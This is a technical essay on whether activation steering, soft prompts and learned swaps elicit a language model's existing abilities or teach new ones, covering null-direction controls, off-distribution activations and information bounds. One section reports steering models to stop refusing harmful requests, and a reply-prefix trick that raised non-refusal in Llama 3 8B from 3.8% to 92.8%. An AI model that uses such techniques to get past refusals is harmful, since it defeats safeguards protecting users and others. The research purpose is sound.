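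Testing maps of several capacities is also more informative than testing just one. The evaluator can start with a fixed direction, such as a difference of averages, then try rotations, general linear maps, and small neural networks. At each step, they fit the same kind of map to the trained model, to an untrained copy, and to the trained model with arbitrary answers. On Pythia-410m, a one-layer map would have distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, but with an eight-layer map both scored nearly perfectly.

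If a small map succeeds on the trained model and fails on both controls, the model probably already contained most of what the intervention needed. If only a large map succeeds, the model may store the ability non-linearly, or the map may have taught it. To tell which, the evaluator needs to test the map on new material, like the new names in the indirect object task. If no small map succeeds, the evaluator can report finding no linear encoding, but not that the ability is absent.

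## Is a steering effect specific to its direction?

A steering vector made from a difference of averages is less flexible than a learned swap, because no optimiser fits it to the answers. But adding any sufficiently large vector to a model's activations will change what it writes, so a change in behaviour doesn't show that the direction mattered. Researchers test whether it did by adding null directions, vectors built to lack the steering vector's content, and comparing the effects.

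### From contrasting examples to a vector

The difference-of-averages recipe is called contrastive activation addition. To build a vector for refusal, the experimenter takes a set of requests and gives each one two answers, one that refuses and one that complies. They run the model on both versions of request i and save its activations at the answer, hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻. The vector is the average difference over n requests:

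v = (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ, with dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻

Subtraction cancels whatever the two versions share, such as the topic of the request, and averaging removes most of the quirks of single pairs. The vector keeps all consistent differences between the two sets of answers, including any the experimenter didn't intend. Adding v should make refusal more likely when the strength is positive and less likely when it is negative.

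### Three null directions

The simplest control is a random vector with the same norm as v. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it will be almost perpendicular to v. If v has a much larger effect than the random vector, the size of the push can't fully explain the difference. In *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026), pushing a small Qwen model along a direction that separates English from Chinese made 99.4% of its output Chinese on English prompts, compared with 2.7% for random vectors of the same norm. In the late layers of a small Llama model, however, random vectors also made the output language drift.

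A stricter null keeps the same texts and activations but shuffles the labels. The experimenter flips the sign of each difference dᵢ with probability one half, averages the results, and rescales the average to the length of v. This removes only the consistent link between the label and the difference, so it tests whether any average of such differences would have worked.

Two vectors of equal length can still disturb a model to very different degrees, because its later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. The third null therefore matches the disturbance instead of the length. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's original next-token probabilities p and its steered ones q:

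KL(p ‖ q) = Σₜ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)]

The sum covers every token t in the vocabulary and is zero if steering changes nothing. If the model originally gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and steering makes both 50%, the divergence is about 0.37. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) introduced this kind of control in *SteerCheck*. They measured the divergence on prompts unrelated to the behaviour and adjusted the strength of each vector, real or null, until the divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11.

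Their reason for preferring KL to length comes from an approximation for small pushes. If c is the strength and s is the behaviour score, then

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

change in s ≈ √(2 KL) × (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

where the matrix F describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to a push in each direction, and ∇s is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Once the KL is fixed, only how well a vector lines up with ∇s, allowing for the model's sensitivity, can make one vector more effective than another. The match holds only for the unrelated prompts used to measure it, and other prompts could give a different result.

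### Results for 109 frozen settings

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) ran all three controls on four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The seven behaviours included refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). Raj chose the layer on validation data, then picked the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping drops in score on three general benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj froze these settings before the final test, which gave 109 different settings with a nonzero strength.

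The model chose between two answers, one of which showed the behaviour. Steering moved the probability of that answer in the intended direction by an average of 0.124. The average for each null was between 0.001 and 0.004. Raj drew 20 null directions of each kind per setting and counted how often the real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of theirs.

| Model | Settings | Mean gain | Beats random, same length (%) | Beats shuffled labels (%) | Beats random, same KL (%) |
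|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23 | 0.168 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 91.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.088 | 90.6 | 53.1 | 84.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 0.163 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 0.081 | 100.0 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| All | 109 | 0.124 | 96.3 | 72.5 | 84.4 |

The last three columns are more informative than the near-zero averages. A random vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so the effects of many random vectors tend to cancel even if each one is large. Raj also steered each behaviour up and down and counted movement in the intended direction as positive, so a disturbance that always pushed the model towards refusal, for example, would count as a gain when steering refusal up and a loss when steering it down.

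A control also needs enough null vectors. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter story-writing model towards or away from events that change relationships between characters. Their control was a single random direction, so we can't tell whether its effect is typical of random directions.

Raj's 20 draws are better than one but still few. A vector that beats all 20 has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048. If none of the 109 settings had a real effect, about five would still beat all 20 by chance. Raj therefore treats the percentages as descriptive. The settings also aren't independent, because they reuse 28 vectors, one for each model and behaviour, at different strengths and signs. The results are good evidence that the vectors generally work better than the nulls, but they don't establish that the effect in any one setting is specific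 to its direction.

### Why shuffled labels are hard to beat

The KL-matched control is meant to be the strictest, yet Raj's vectors beat it more often than they beat the shuffled-label control. Luo and colleagues' results suggest why. Suppose all the differences dᵢ were identical. Shuffling the labels would reverse some of them, and their average would be a shorter copy of v, pointing the same way or the opposite way. After rescaling, about half of the shuffled vectors would be exact copies of v, so a perfectly consistent direction could not beat its shuffled-label control.

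Real differences vary, but often share enough for the same problem to arise. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Luo and colleagues show that the cosines between shuffled vectors and v have a standard deviation of roughly

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where u is v scaled to length 1 and rms is the root mean square over pairs. A measures how much of a typical difference lies along the average one. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more examples won't necessarily solve the problem.

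A test of a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B used 320 draws of each null, with the KL divergence matched throughout. The nulls were random vectors, shuffled vectors, and random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations varied most.

| Null directions | Standard deviation of cosine with v | 95th percentile of effect | Draws that beat the real effect of 4.23 |
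|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Mixtures of the main directions | 0.338 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.577 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The four shuffled vectors that beat the real one all had cosines above 0.80 with it. Because of them, the average effect had an adjusted p-value of 0.016 and missed the study's strict threshold of 0.01. Luo and colleagues argue that this overlap limits what the test can distinguish but doesn't by itself invalidate it. They recommend publishing A and the cosines with any shuffled-label result. In this case, the narrow miss is weak evidence against the real vector, because some of the shuffled vectors were nearly the same as it.

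Beating the random directions was also limited evidence that the effect was specific to v. The random directions had an average effect of 1.12, about a quarter of v's, even though they were almost perpendicular to it. Null vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to v had 73% of its effect. The direction clearly mattered, since reversing v changed the effect from 4.23 to −3.90, but many rather different directions also produced much of the effect.

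Luo and colleagues also required the vector to beat the nulls on the items it helped least, and it failed this requirement against all three kinds of null. They don't know how sensitive this part of the test is, so the failure is weak evidence that the vector's effect isn't specific to its direction. Another vector, which made models continue English text in French, passed the full test on both Qwen and DeepSeek models.

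### Specific to a letter, a format or a meaning

A direction can beat every null and still control something other than the behaviour it is named after. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about whether an action was taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. Option A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. A vector that pushes towards "expected" should favour whichever letter now carries that meaning, while one that pushes towards C should still favour C.

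With the original assignment of answer letters, the vectors moved the model by 4.63 on a logarithmic scale, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. Across the five other ways of assigning the letters, the push towards the original letter was between 3.00 and 4.13, while the push towards the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. The vectors were therefore specific, but mostly to the answer letters. A component with 15.4% of their squared length accounted for 96.3% of the letter effect. When the researchers built the vectors from activations saved before the model had read the answer options, the letter effect almost disappeared.

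The problem varied between tasks and models. On another set of moral judgements, the vectors' effects tracked the meaning of the answers more than their letters. On a test of logical relations between sentences, the effects tracked meaning in Qwen but letters in three other models. Raj scored answers by meaning instead of by a fixed letter, so a simple preference for one letter should largely cancel wherever the letters vary between questions. An evaluator can check for this problem with little extra work by freezing the vector and then reassigning the letters.

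To check what their vectors represented, Luo and colleagues also tested them on the same facts with the user wrong and with the user right. The vectors for Qwen and DeepSeek raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, but in three of the four combinations of model and scoring method, they lowered it when the user was right. The vectors were meant to make the models truthful, but had apparently made them contradict the user. A test with only mistaken users would have missed this.

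Multiple-choice results also carry over unevenly to open-ended answers. Raj had the models answer 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

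Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Hallucination rose whichever way Raj steered, which looks more like general disruption than control. Raj didn't validate the scores against human ratings. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, also fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points, although the drop was statistically significant in only 14 of 56 settings.

### Gains in reasoning and knowledge

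Most of this evidence is about behaviours, but evaluators usually want to know whether a model can do a task. Studies of reasoning and knowledge mostly use a random vector, the simplest control, and their results depend on what else the optimiser can adjust.

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed steering with steering whose strength depends on the input. At each layer, an optimiser uses ten worked answers to fit a vector that calculates the strength from the current activation. For Qwen2.5 7B, these vectors contain about 100,000 adjustable numbers in total. The 11 tasks include mathematics, general knowledge, coding and translation, as well as style.

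| Method on Qwen2.5 7B | Average score on 11 tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| No steering or instruction | 31.8 |
| Random direction, fixed strength | 32.0 |
| Direction from a probe, fixed strength | 65.1 |
| Random direction, trained strength | 72.4 |
| Direction from a probe, trained strength | 86.5 |
| Written instruction | 80.1 |

With a fixed strength, random directions did nothing, so the usual control would have made the effect look highly specific. With a trained strength, random directions beat the probe's direction with a fixed strength, and they were competitive with its trained version on six of the 11 tasks, including mathematics and general knowledge. Much of the gain therefore came from learning when and how strongly to steer. On GSM8K, the model scored 32% without an instruction, 90% with a written one and 88% with the trained version of the probe's direction. It could already solve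 most of the problems, so the gain isn't evidence that the ten examples taught it mathematics. An intervention can thus elicit an ability even through a random direction.

An experiment in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite. It steers a base model with several learned vectors, at strengths set by a small trained network, to close the gap in mathematical accuracy between it and a version trained to reason. Replacing the learned vectors with random ones of the same length made the model less accurate than it was without steering, widening the gap by 28% in a small model and 13% in a large one. But the strengths still came from the network trained on the learned vectors. Hsu and colleagues fitted the strength to the random direction itself, which is closer to a matched budget and a fairer test of what random directions can do.

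Examining what a vector does can be more informative than comparing it with nulls. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studies steering vectors, trained by reinforcement learning, that recover much of the benefit of fine-tuning on mathematics. The vector at the last layer works mainly by making the model more likely to start its answer with words such as "To" and "Step". Those words contain almost no mathematics, so the knowledge needed to finish the solution must come from the weights.

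Steering can fail to elicit factual knowledge that a model has, so a low steering score doesn't show that the model lacks it. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared difference-of-averages vectors with written prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. Steering slightly beat prompting for personality traits, scoring 90.8 out of 100 against 87.9. For impersonating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored only 51.4, while a prompt that named the person scored 89.1.

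### A specific direction can still teach

Taught information is a problem again with optimised vectors, because the training examples can determine the vector's direction. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) froze the weights of Gemma 3 12B and trained only a vector added to a city's codename, such as "City 12345". The training data gave distances and compass directions between known cities and the codenamed city. In some cases, the steered model could then name the real city and answer other questions about it.

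For instance, the model's weights already held what it knew about Tokyo but not the link between the codename and Tokyo, so the vector had to supply that link. A random vector would almost never pick out the right city, so the trained one should easily beat any set of random controls. It would be highly specific, but it would also have taught the model the one fact it lacked. Wang and colleagues also found that, for codenames that stood for mathematical functions, training from different random starting points gave vectors with little similarity to each other. A direction can therefore beat random ones without being the model's only way to represent something.

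A vector fitted to the security-flaw labels may likewise detect only one project's naming habits and still beat random vectors of any length or KL. It should also beat vectors fitted to shuffled labels, because shuffling breaks the labels' link with both the names and the flaw. A control with arbitrary answers, like "dog" and "give" in CausalGym, would be more useful because it would show whether the same data and effort could impose an arbitrary link.

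## Does the intervention produce activations the model never has on its own?

Even a steering vector that beats every null direction may work by putting the model into a state that no ordinary input produces. Training shaped the later layers on states that came from text, so their output on a very different state, called an off-distribution activation, is a by-product of that training. If the vectors tuned on the security flaw raised the score to 90% through such states, the score would be weak evidence that the model could spot the flaw unaided.

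### Measuring how unusual a state is

The simplest check is the relative norm, which Srivastav used to measure the dose of steering:

ρ = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

Comparing the size of the change with the size of the original activation h catches crude overshooting, but it ignores the direction of the change and the sensitivity of the layer. In both of Srivastav's models, steering the final layers changed the language easily but consistently produced repetitive text. In Qwen, steering the layers just before the last one produced fluent text.

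The Mahalanobis distance takes direction into account:

D(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here μ is the mean of the activations on ordinary inputs, and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose an activation has only two entries, which vary independently around zero with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The states (10, 0) and (0, 10) both have a norm of 10, but the first is one standard deviation from the mean, while the second is ten standard deviations away and would practically never occur on ordinary inputs. *Steering Awareness* (2025) derives a closely related formula, α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), for how easily a model can learn to detect that someone has added a vector v at strength α.

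This distance treats the ordinary states as one elliptical cloud. If they form a ring instead, the empty centre gets a distance of zero. Language model activations can form curved shapes. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested steering on questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. Steering in a straight line led far from the activation manifold, the surface near which ordinary activations lie. Steering along the surface gave outputs more like the model's natural ones. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model's predictions followed a bell curve centred on 300. Steering them in a straight line towards 700 made the curve much too wide by the time it reached 500.

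An evaluator can handle curved shapes by measuring the distance from an altered activation to the nearest ones in a stored sample of ordinary activations. The result depends on which texts are in the sample, and with thousands of dimensions, even a new ordinary activation may be far from everything in it. The evaluator therefore needs to know how far new ordinary activations usually are from the sample.

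The evaluator can also measure reconstruction error by fitting a model to ordinary activations, using it to reproduce the tested state, and measuring what is lost. A simple version finds the main directions of variation among the nearest ordinary states and measures how much of the tested state lies outside them. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model to learn the shape of the manifold and keep steered activations near it. However, a large error can reflect a poor model of the activations, and a flexible enough model may also reproduce unusual states well.

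### Pathways that are normally silent

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an unusual state can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Their smallest example is a network that reads a number x, computes three hidden values, and outputs x again:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first unit carries x but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third carries x to the output. If we run the network on 1 and copy in the third unit's value from a run on 5, the output becomes 5, as it should.

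Now suppose we swap along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which mixes the first two units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The swap uses the difference between the inputs in the disconnected unit to change the dormant one. The new state has a norm of 3.7, between the norms of the two ordinary states (1.4 and 7.1), so checking the norm would not reveal the problem. A check that accounts for natural variation would catch it, because the second unit never varies on ordinary inputs.

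Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object identification task. They used DAS to learn one direction in a feedforward step that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream. They measured what percentage of the model's preference for the right name disappeared after a swap. At 100%, the preference is gone on average, and above that it is reversed.

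| What the swap copied | Preference removed (%) | Answers switched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feedforward activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned feedforward direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

The learned feedforward direction removed almost half of the preference, although copying the entire activation slightly strengthened the preference. The feedforward direction lost most of its effect without the part that the next weight matrix multiplies to zero, while the residual direction kept about nine tenths of its effect.

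Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* how swapping part of an activation can have a larger effect than swapping all of it. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In GPT-2's feedforward step, the rest of the activation must therefore have had an opposing effect of about 55 points. Training that rewards a larger effect favours parts that the rest of the activation opposes, because the rest can be left out of the swap. On CausalGym, DAS scored a median of two to three times as high as copying the whole state. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to target the effect the network itself produces. Copying the whole state is thus a useful reference for any learned swap, since it involves no training and inserts a state that the model had at that point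 on another input.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the test of removing the disconnected part. They applied it to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees is responsible for the output. That unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a part that the output weights cancel, and without that part the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5. The swap keeps only 20% of its effect, so the test would reject the correct direction. They argue that ordinary activations vary along directions that later weights ignore, and that this is simply how networks represent their inputs.

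Wu and colleagues also read the GPT-2 result differently. GPT-2 is right 91.6% of the time on this task, and the intervention switched 4.2% of its answers, which looks to them like a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that several parts, each removing half of the model's preference, could together reverse it. In a further experiment on recalled facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction can just return the answer it was trained on.

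The objection to the test seems right, so failing the test doesn't prove that an intervention used a dormant pathway. But the feedforward direction remains suspect because copying the whole activation didn't help. The two groups also disagree more about the word "illusion" than about GPT-2. In Wu and colleagues' own searches, interventions on the residual stream switched about 70% of the answers and interventions on the feedforward activations switched 4%. They too concluded that the feedforward activations held hardly any of the relevant information.

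### Harmless and harmful divergence

Even the correct swap in the toy network creates a state that never occurs naturally. Copying only the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), but the first and third units are always equal on ordinary inputs. This mismatch doesn't affect the output, because the output ignores the first unit.

Grant, Han and colleagues make this distinction general in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. A divergence v is harmless to the next computation if the weights W cancel it:

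W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh, when Wv = 0

The same applies to any series of later layers whose output is unchanged by v. A divergence is harmful, or "pernicious", if it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs, or if it causes a change in behaviour that appears only in some other context.

Grant and colleagues show that some kind of divergence from natural activations is hard to avoid. If natural states fill a disc of radius r, then combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc. They prove that something similar happens for nearly every other shape. In practice, difference-of-averages vectors, DAS and sparse autoencoders (networks that rebuild activations from a few active features) all produced sets of states that were further from natural states than two samples of natural states were from each other.

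A small constructed network shows how adding a difference of averages can do harm. Given two examples of class A and two of class B, adding the average difference between the classes makes the network label both B examples as A. One gets this label through a unit that a natural A example also uses, and the other through a unit that is inactive on all four natural examples. Moving the second example's altered state back among the natural A states turns that unit off, and the network no longer labels the example A. So even a steering vector made entirely from the model's own activations can switch on a new pathway. In an extended version of the network, the same change has no visible effect in one context but produces a third, wrong class in another, and it is impossible to test every context.

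Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent divergence by training swaps to land near natural states that have the intended properties. On simulated data with ten classes, this cut the earth mover's distance between swapped and natural states (how much one set must move to match the other) from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Swaps that diverged more tended to be less accurate on classes they hadn't been trained on, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway, and they found no general way to identify the harmful cases.

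Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim. An unnatural pathway does not weaken the claim that someone with access to the weights can get the model to find security flaws, but it seriously weakens the further claim that the model finds them that way by itself.

### Checking the later layers

A small change to a model's activations can grow as it passes through the network, for instance by switching on a unit that affects everything after it. The activations may therefore look ordinary where the intervention acts and become unusual later. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well various checks deal with this. They planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. Each pathway had a threshold just above anything the benchmark prompts reached, so the models behaved normally on those prompts. Liu and Chen could then switch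 the pathways off to tell exactly which successful interventions had depended on them.

AUROC measures how well each check distinguishes successes through a planted pathway from genuine ones. The table gives the AUROC range across the four models and two tasks (choosing a pronoun or a verb form).

| Check | Pathway pushes neurons out of their usual range | Each neuron stays within its usual range |
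|---|---|---|
| Nearest ordinary states, or local reconstruction error | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Reconstruction error at later layers | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| Holding later neurons within their usual range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving the state near ordinary ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Many scores for the nearest-state check are well below 0.5, so successes through a hidden pathway were often closer to ordinary states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small intervention was enough to change the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needed a larger one. An evaluator who discarded the most unusual states could therefore remove genuine successes and keep those that used a hidden pathway.

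The last two checks test whether the unusual activity matters. They rerun the model with each later neuron held within its range on ordinary runs that give the same answer, and measure how much of the decision disappears. This works well when single neurons leave their usual range but is unreliable when only the combination of values is unnatural.

DAS readily found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on the pathways that pushed neurons out of range. In GPT-2, a penalty on unusual activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5%.

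In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. The main exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of DAS's successes on verbs looked suspicious when Liu and Chen barred it from using the most obvious directions. These results are only partly reassuring, because the same check caught 80% to 94% of the planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range but at most 2.6% of those that kept each neuron in range. Liu and Chen also didn't test soft prompts.

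### Can a text prompt reach the same state?

A natural state can also be defined as one that some text would produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost never leads to such a state. Prompts up to a given length are finite in number, so they produce finitely many points in a continuous space, and a steered activation will almost certainly match none of them.

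They also tried to recover prompts from activations in three models with about a billion weights or fewer, testing every token in the vocabulary at each position. This worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token every time on steered ones. The nearest tokens usually reproduced the original prompt, and running the model on that text gave the unsteered behaviour.

The proof's standard is too strict for an evaluator, because even a tiny shift would almost certainly produce activations that no prompt matches exactly. Nearly every soft prompt would fail for the same reason. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a text prompt could come. Their measured distances are more informative, because the steered states were far from the state that any candidate token produced.

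Text can still produce the same behaviour through different activations. Mishra and colleagues steered models to stop refusing harmful requests, then tried to get the same result with up to 64 examples of answered requests in the prompt. With 32 or more examples, a small Llama model often stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. Making the reply start with "Here" raised the share of requests that Llama 3 8B didn't refuse from 3.8% to 92.8%, compared with 99.0% for steering. On a version trained to resist internal perturbations, "Here" never worked, while steering succeeded 91% of the time. Evaluators therefore have to test separately which behaviours text can produce.

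Studies of soft prompts mostly compare the learned vectors with the model's token embeddings. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) found that in five of six models, the vectors had a median cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.34 with the nearest token, which did not reveal what the vector had learned. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tuned soft prompts for vision-language models and found that the nearest words stayed close to those the search had started from. The two findings are compatible, because a vector can move a long way without getting closer to another word. Neither finding shows whether the prompts cause unusual activations in later layers.

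### How much should an unusual state count?

If an intervention produces activations the model never has on its own, the claim that the model could show the ability unaided is weaker, because the later layers may be doing something they never do on ordinary inputs. But such activations don't prove that the intervention supplied the ability. In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, the steered activations matched no prompt, yet ordinary examples and a single word also got models to answer. The models could already write such answers, and steering only stopped them from refusing.

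Natural activations don't prove elicitation either. A written prompt that explains the security flaw produces natural activations while teaching the model what to look for. Copying the whole state from a run whose prompt contained the answer would also insert a natural state, but one that includes the answer. When the query left out the name of the object to find, the tuned soft prompts for images and text moved close to image patches of that object. They resembled ordinary inputs and supplied the missing information.

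An evaluator can move the changed activations back towards ordinary ones and measure the score again. If the gain survives, unusual activations are a less likely explanation, though the intervention may still have supplied the answer. If the gain disappears, it may have depended on a hidden pathway, or the correction may have erased a signal the model could use. To see how much useful signal the correction normally removes, the evaluator can repeat it on an intervention known to work through the model's own mechanism.

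## How much information does the intervention supply?

An intervention can teach a model no more information than it contains. Evaluators can put an upper limit on that amount by counting bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If an intervention can contain very little information, teaching is a less plausible explanation for a large gain in performance.

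Take a model of width 4,096, an evaluator who stores each number in 16 bits, and 800 training questions with four options each.

| Item | Calculation | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt of 20 vectors | 20 × 4,096 × 16 | 1,310,720 |
| One steering vector | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 |
| 800 four-way labels | 800 × log₂ 4 | 1,600 |

The soft prompt could store all the labels more than 800 times over, and even the steering vector could store them about 41 times.

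### Two upper bounds

The parameter count is a loose bound on the information supplied because many different parameter settings make the model behave the same way. Changing the last few bits of an entry rarely changes an answer. The optimiser also starts from arbitrary values, and any trace of them in the finished prompt is unrelated to the task.

The labels give a second bound. Suppose the evaluator fixes the model, the questions, the starting values and the training procedure, so that the finished prompt depends only on the labels. There are 4⁸⁰⁰, or 2¹⁶⁰⁰, possible lists of labels, so training can produce at most that many different prompts. The prompt therefore carries no more than 1,600 bits about the labels, however many numbers it contains.

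Donoway and colleagues describe the same idea as a way to send a trained model. The sender transmits only the labels, and a recipient with the same starting model, questions and procedure repeats the training. If the current model gives a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so labels the model already predicts need few bits. If p were 0.9 for every label, all 800 would take about 122 bits. Their measure of what a model learns, excess description length, builds on this code.

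The smaller of the two bounds limits how much information the intervention can supply. In classification, the labels usually set that bound, but written answers contain much more information. If a worked solution has 100 tokens and each carries one bit, 800 solutions contain 80,000 bits, which is more than the steering vector can hold. The label bound also excludes information in the questions. An evaluator who writes or selects them with the task in mind may supply information through their wording.

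A low bound can rule out memorisation. To get a fraction 1 − e of n arbitrary yes-or-no labels right, an intervention needs about

n [1 − H(e)] bits, with H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

In the security flaw example, storing the 1,000 labels with 90% accuracy takes 531 bits. An intervention with room for only 200 bits couldn't have stored them that accurately, so it must have relied on some regularity in the data or on the model.

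An intervention that can supply only a little information could still teach the model a rule, because rules can be short. The rule "Answer yes if the code copies input into a buffer without checking its length" takes about 620 bits as plain text. A rule about one project's variable names could be shorter.

### Choosing the best of many

Evaluators rarely fit just one intervention. They may try five layers, four strengths, five learning rates and ten random starts, and keep the best of the 1,000 combinations. Picking one of N interventions adds up to log₂ N bits, or about ten bits here, because that is enough to record which one was picked. Rewriting a prompt after seeing each score adds information in the same way, even if nobody counted the attempts.

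Choosing the best of 1,000 interventions supplies at most ten bits of information, which is too little to teach a model computer security but enough to inflate its test score. If every intervention leaves the model guessing at random on 200 yes-or-no questions, the best will score about 61% on average, but its expected score on new questions will be 50%. The evaluator should therefore choose the intervention using one set of questions and report its score on another.

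*Beyond Owls* (2026) searched for a steering vector that would help a model count letters. The search covered five layers, then different learning rates, batch sizes, training lengths and schedules. The best vector had 2,048 numbers and raised accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8% on 3,300 validation examples. Chance differences on a set that large are around one percentage point, so picking the best of many vectors can explain little of the gain. But the training data only had counts from 0 to 10, and on 1,500 examples with counts from 11 to 15 the steered model scored 0.0%. A model that had learned to count by a different method, through its attention layers, scored 11.1% on these examples. The vector had apparently captured something narrower than counting, perhaps a preference for the answers common in training. A vector of 2,048 numbers is small by the standards of fine-tuning, but large enough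 to encode such a preference.

### How few parameters are enough?

The budgets in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* go much lower. As mentioned earlier, 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap to full fine-tuning, and thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fits the relation between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. To illustrate with made-up constants, the curve

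share recovered = 1 / [1 + (100/P)^0.64]

gives 19% for P = 10 parameters, 50% for 100, 81% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. The second half of the gain takes far more parameters than the first. According to the paper, the logistic pattern holds across task formats, domains, model families and sizes, including reasoning models.

At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits, the same as the 800 labels above. The researchers chose the parameters at random, independently of the task, so the list of positions carries no information about it. If an optimiser had used the labels to pick the best 100 out of 7 billion, the list alone could have carried about 2,750 bits.

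The results are upper bounds on the number of parameters needed, because a better choice might do as well with fewer. The paper suggests a simple picture in which each parameter helps encode how to reach knowledge the model already has, and it presents the relation as a possible way to distinguish elicitation from teaching. This is plausible for the first few hundred bits but less convincing for the last part of the gap, where tens of thousands of parameters leave room for a fair amount of teaching.

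Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went down to a single parameter. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix W of the model to

W′ = W + UΣ (Σᵢ vᵢPᵢ) Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W and describe its strongest directions. Each Pᵢ is a small, fixed random matrix, and training adjusts only the numbers vᵢ, which many layers can share. The change can therefore only recombine directions that are already prominent in the model's weights.

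In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, in two ways. In supervised training the model imitated worked solutions, and in reinforcement learning it wrote its own solutions and was rewarded when the final answer was right.

| Trained parameters | Room in bits | Reinforcement learning (%) | Supervised training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 76 | 76 |
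| 13 | 208 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 1,920 | 95 | 84 |

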